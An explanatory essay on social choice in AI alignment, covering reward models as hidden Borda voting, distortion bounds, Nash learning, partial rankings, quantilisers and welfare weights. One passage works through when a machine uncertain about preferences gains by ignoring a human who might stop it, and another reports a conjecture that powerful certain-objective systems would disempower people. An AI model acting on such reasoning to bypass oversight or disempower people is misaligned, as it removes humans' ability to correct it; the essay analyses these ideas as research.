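Chatbot developers already combine the judgements of many people, though they seldom call it voting. They train reward models on people's comparisons of answers, and these models give each answer a single score even when people disagreed. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the standard method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins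 against the others.

Suppose a town of 100 people can cut taxes, build clinics or build a stadium. Sixty people rank the tax cut first, the clinics second and the stadium last. The other forty rank the clinics first, the stadium second and the tax cut last.

| | Against tax cut | Against clinics | Against stadium | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax cut | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Clinics | 40% | | 100% | **70%** |
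| Stadium | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

A majority ranks the tax cut first, and it beats each of the other options by 60 to 40, but the clinics have the highest Borda count. A reward model trained on these comparisons would therefore score the clinics highest. The clinics may be a reasonable compromise, because nobody ranks them last.

The compromise is odd, though, because it depends on the stadium, which nobody ranks first. Without the stadium, the tax cut wins by 60 to 40, so whoever decides which options people compare can change the winner. People can also change it by lying. If the sixty supporters of the tax cut claim to prefer the stadium to the clinics, the averages become 60% for the tax cut, 50% for the stadium and 40% for the clinics, and the tax cut wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who rate a chatbot's answers have the same kind of incentive to lie.

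The raters may also be contractors who don't represent society. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that training a reward model on their pooled labels produces a system that follows a hidden voting rule instead of society's preferences.

### Strong and weak preferences

Like a majority vote, the Borda count ignores how much an option matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. A few could not afford college without it. Training on everyone's comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out.

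We can put invented numbers on this. Suppose 30% of students gain 1 point of utility from an answer that mentions the grant and nothing from one that doesn't. The other 70% gain 0.2 from an answer that omits it and nothing from one that mentions it. Mentioning the grant gives an average of 0.30, and omitting it gives 0.14. People don't always choose the answer that is better for them, so the usual model makes their choices partly random:

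probability of choosing the better answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in utility))

A larger β means more consistent choices. With β = 5, students who need the grant choose the answer that mentions it 99.3% of the time, and the others choose that answer 27% of the time. The answer wins only 48.6% of all comparisons, so the chatbot omits the grant, and students' average utility is less than half of what it could have been.

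Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how bad this can get. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average the method delivers, in the worst case. In the grant example the ratio is 0.30/0.14, or about 2.1. They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

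which is about 2.5 when β = 5. The cause is that a comparison shows how strongly someone feels only through how reliably they choose, and reliability levels off. A person who gains 0.5 from an answer chooses it 92% of the time, and one who gains twice as much chooses it 99% of the time. Their votes look almost the same.

For large β, the distortion of standard preference training is at least about β, twice the unavoidable minimum. When developers also keep the trained model close to the starting one, as they usually do, the distortion can grow exponentially with β or have no limit, depending on how they choose the pairs to compare. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback seeks a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. Its distortion stays close to the minimum in both settings. In the town, it would select the tax cut. It would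 still omit the Pell Grant, because it too uses only the comparisons. These distortion figures are for the worst case, so they don't measure how much ordinary users lose.

A system can also do well on average while serving one group badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that the guarantee for Nash learning does not extend to subgroups of users, and investigates whether a model that knows something about each user could offer it to several groups at once. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats maximising average utility, limiting harm and preventing lies as different goals over the same set of possible outcomes. Its main example of a rule under which nobody gains by lying is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows her wishes. The town would have a 60% chance of cutting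 taxes and a 40% chance of building clinics, and a compromise that everyone ranked second would never win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to preserve information about the disagreement by using a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one. They tested it on a data set in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless, but the model had no labels showing which criterion each rater had used. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. One version of the new model, which judged each answer by the bottom of its range, did so 13.4% of the time. It was slightly less accurate in judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts, at 66.2% compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

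### Leaving some comparisons open

Eckersley goes further and argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not use an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes, because the principles in the impossibility theorems about populations produce a circular ranking of outcomes.

Suppose A is better than B under one principle, B is better than C under a second, and C is better than A under a third. Eckersley's first proposal is a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs undecided. Here at least two of the three pairs must stay undecided, because any two of these comparisons determine the third. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C, and the third principle is false.

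His second proposal gives each complete ranking a probability. The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB each break exactly one of the principles, so if each has a probability of a third, every principle has a one-in-three chance of being wrong. No choice of probabilities can bring all three below a third, because every ranking breaks at least one principle. For a circle of n + 1 principles, Eckersley proves that the largest of these chances can be reduced to 1/(n + 1) but no lower.

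A system built this way would not be certain, for instance, that adding forty barely happy people improves a society of five. Eckersley also conjectures that powerful systems whose objectives are open-ended and certain would almost always try to disempower anyone who might get in their way, whereas systems with uncertain objectives would leave people alone unless those people threatened a wide range of objectives. He offers no proof of either claim.

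The main weakness, which Eckersley acknowledges, is that the system still has to act. It could do nothing, ask a person or choose at random, but a hospital that can't decide which patient gets the last bed shouldn't leave it empty. Probabilities don't remove the difficulty. In the example, A is better than B with a probability of two thirds, as is B than C and C than A, so a system that always switched to the probably better option would never settle on one. Eckersley suggests acting only when one option leads by a clear margin and otherwise asking for supervision, but the supervisors would then face the same cycle.

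### Machines that are unsure what people want

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that machines should aim to satisfy human preferences, start out unsure what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do.

This gives a machine a reason to let people stop it. Suppose a machine estimates that a plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 20% chance of being worth −20. The expected value of going ahead is 8 − 4 = 4, so the machine would go ahead if it couldn't consult anyone. If it asks a person first, and the person approves only good plans, the expected value is 8, because the person blocks the bad case. A machine that was certain the plan was good would expect to gain nothing by asking.

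The incentive to ask weakens if people make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 8(1 − e) − 4e, or 8 − 12e. This falls below 4 when e is above one third, and the machine does better by ignoring the person. It could also wrongly ignore the person if it mistook an unfamiliar preference for an error.

Inverse reinforcement learning, the usual method for learning preferences from behaviour, looks for the reward that would make the observed behaviour optimal. Kasy argues that this can correct the weights a machine gives to things it can measure, but can't teach the machine about things it can't measure. A machine that watched parents choose schools might learn how much they care about test results and distance, but not that they also want their children to be treated kindly.

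There may not even be a complete set of preferences to learn. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's example of someone choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet purely by taste. She has tried both and finds neither tastier. If they were exactly equal, adding whipped cream to the pie, which she likes better that way, should make her prefer the pie, but often it doesn't. Chang calls such options "on a par". A partial ranking can represent this, but a single score can't, because the sorbet would have to equal both the plain pie and the better pie.

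Goodman concludes that people resolve such choices by committing themselves to one option, and that a machine can't do this for them. Chang argues that the person isn't simply unsure of her own tastes, because she has tried both desserts and has the final say on how they taste to her. People do misjudge small differences, however. The point matters more for public decisions, where a machine might present a commitment that nobody has made as a preference it has discovered.

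### Limits instead of a target

A different approach sets limits on several quantities without combining them. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, compare this to medicine, where a doctor tries to keep blood pressure, insulin and blood fats within healthy ranges for the patient rather than maximise an overall health score. Similarly, a government could consider only policies under which no region's life satisfaction falls below 5 and nobody loses the right to vote.

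Hard limits prevent a system from accepting a disastrous loss in one quantity in exchange for a large gain in another. In the earlier example of the recommendation system, a minimum level of community well-being would have stopped the system from driving well-being to zero. But designers have to think of every limit in advance, as Soares argued about rules for Hibbard's machine. Limits can also conflict. If the budget can't keep both hospital waits under four weeks and school classes under thirty, somebody still has to trade one limit off against the other.

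Kloumann and Tygert would have trusted judges settle such conflicts case by case, and they stress reacting quickly when problems appear. They accept that boundaries may fail if too many people push against them. A fast system that tests thousands of actions a day could be harder to police than a crowd.

### Choosing at random from the better options

A quantiliser uses a single score but doesn't maximise it. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2016, and Eckersley mentions it as one way to act on an uncertain objective. The designers start with a set of ordinary actions, such as those a sensible official might take, each with a probability. The system scores the actions, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random, weighted by their original probabilities.

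In the earlier example of 10,000 policies, the proxy greatly overrated ten. A system that takes the highest-scoring policy is certain to pick one of those ten. A quantiliser with q = 10% chooses at random among the top 1,000, so its chance of picking one of the ten is 1%, and the average true value of its choice is 0.95. In general, a quantiliser makes any harmful action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the original set, even if designers don't know which actions are harmful.

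Quantilisers need an original set of actions that is safe enough. If one ordinary action in 10,000 is disastrous, a quantiliser with q = 1% could choose a disastrous one as often as once in 100 decisions. At that rate, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 independent decisions would be about 63%. Raising q lowers the risk but brings the system closer to doing what officials already do. A quantiliser also can't find an excellent policy that no official would have tried.

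### The case for a single score

Every system that acts makes trade-offs, whether or not anyone writes them down. Kasy expresses this with welfare weights:

change in social welfare = Σ ωᵢ × change in the welfare of person i

The weight ωᵢ is how much society counts a gain to person i. Simply adding up everyone's gains in euros, for example, counts a euro for a billionaire as much as a euro for someone who is starving. Economists can also work backwards from a government's decisions to the weights that would justify them, which shows whose interests the government really serves.

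Hidden weights can also be wasteful. Suppose one ministry adopts a scheme that gives poor households 100 euros and costs rich ones 150, so it must be counting a euro for the poor at least 1.5 times as much as a euro for the rich. Another ministry rejects a scheme that would give the same poor households 100 euros and cost the same rich ones 120, so it must be counting a euro for the poor at most 1.2 times as much. Replacing the first scheme with the second would leave the poor just as well off and save the rich 30 euros. A government that applied one set of weights everywhere would avoid this mistake.

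A written objective also gives the public something to argue about. Kasy thinks people need to understand what a system maximises, what actions it can take and perhaps what data it uses, and considers its inner workings secondary. This is persuasive, but people can contest an objective only if they can see it. Outsiders learned from internal documents that Facebook assigned points to comments and emoji. The inner workings can also matter. For example, two volatility models with nearly the same error led to very different amounts of trading.

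Kloumann and Tygert reject the idea that one number could be enough. People hold different values, they argue, and even one person's choices may not fit a single scale. They use a version of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 billion to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 billion, a 10% chance of $2 billion and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $2 billion to an 11% chance of $1 billion. If v₀, v₁ and v₂ are the values of winning nothing, $1 billion and $2 billion, the two choices require

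0.11v₁ > 0.10v₂ + 0.01v₀ and 0.11v₁ < 0.10v₂ + 0.01v₀

which is impossible. So these people are not maximising the expected value of anything.

This is good evidence against building machines on the assumption that people maximise a fixed utility. It is weaker evidence about how governments should decide, since a common pattern of choices can still be a mistake. Kloumann and Tygert's other examples mostly show that a single number leaves things out, and they conclude that it should not be the *sole* objective. They don't object to a robot vacuum cleaner that follows one. Kasy's view is closer to theirs than his definition of AI suggests, because he accepts that it may be better not to use a powerful optimiser at all where important results can't be measured.

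Even a government that wants an explicit score doesn't have to train it permanently into a system. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) compares a language model trained on one fixed set of weights with an idealised design that keeps a wide range of possible answers and chooses among them once the weights are known. The fixed model does worse whenever the weights in use differ enough from those in training, because training has made the answers that are now best less likely. With the second design, a newly elected government could change the weights without rebuilding the system, provided the system could still produce the options the new weights favour.
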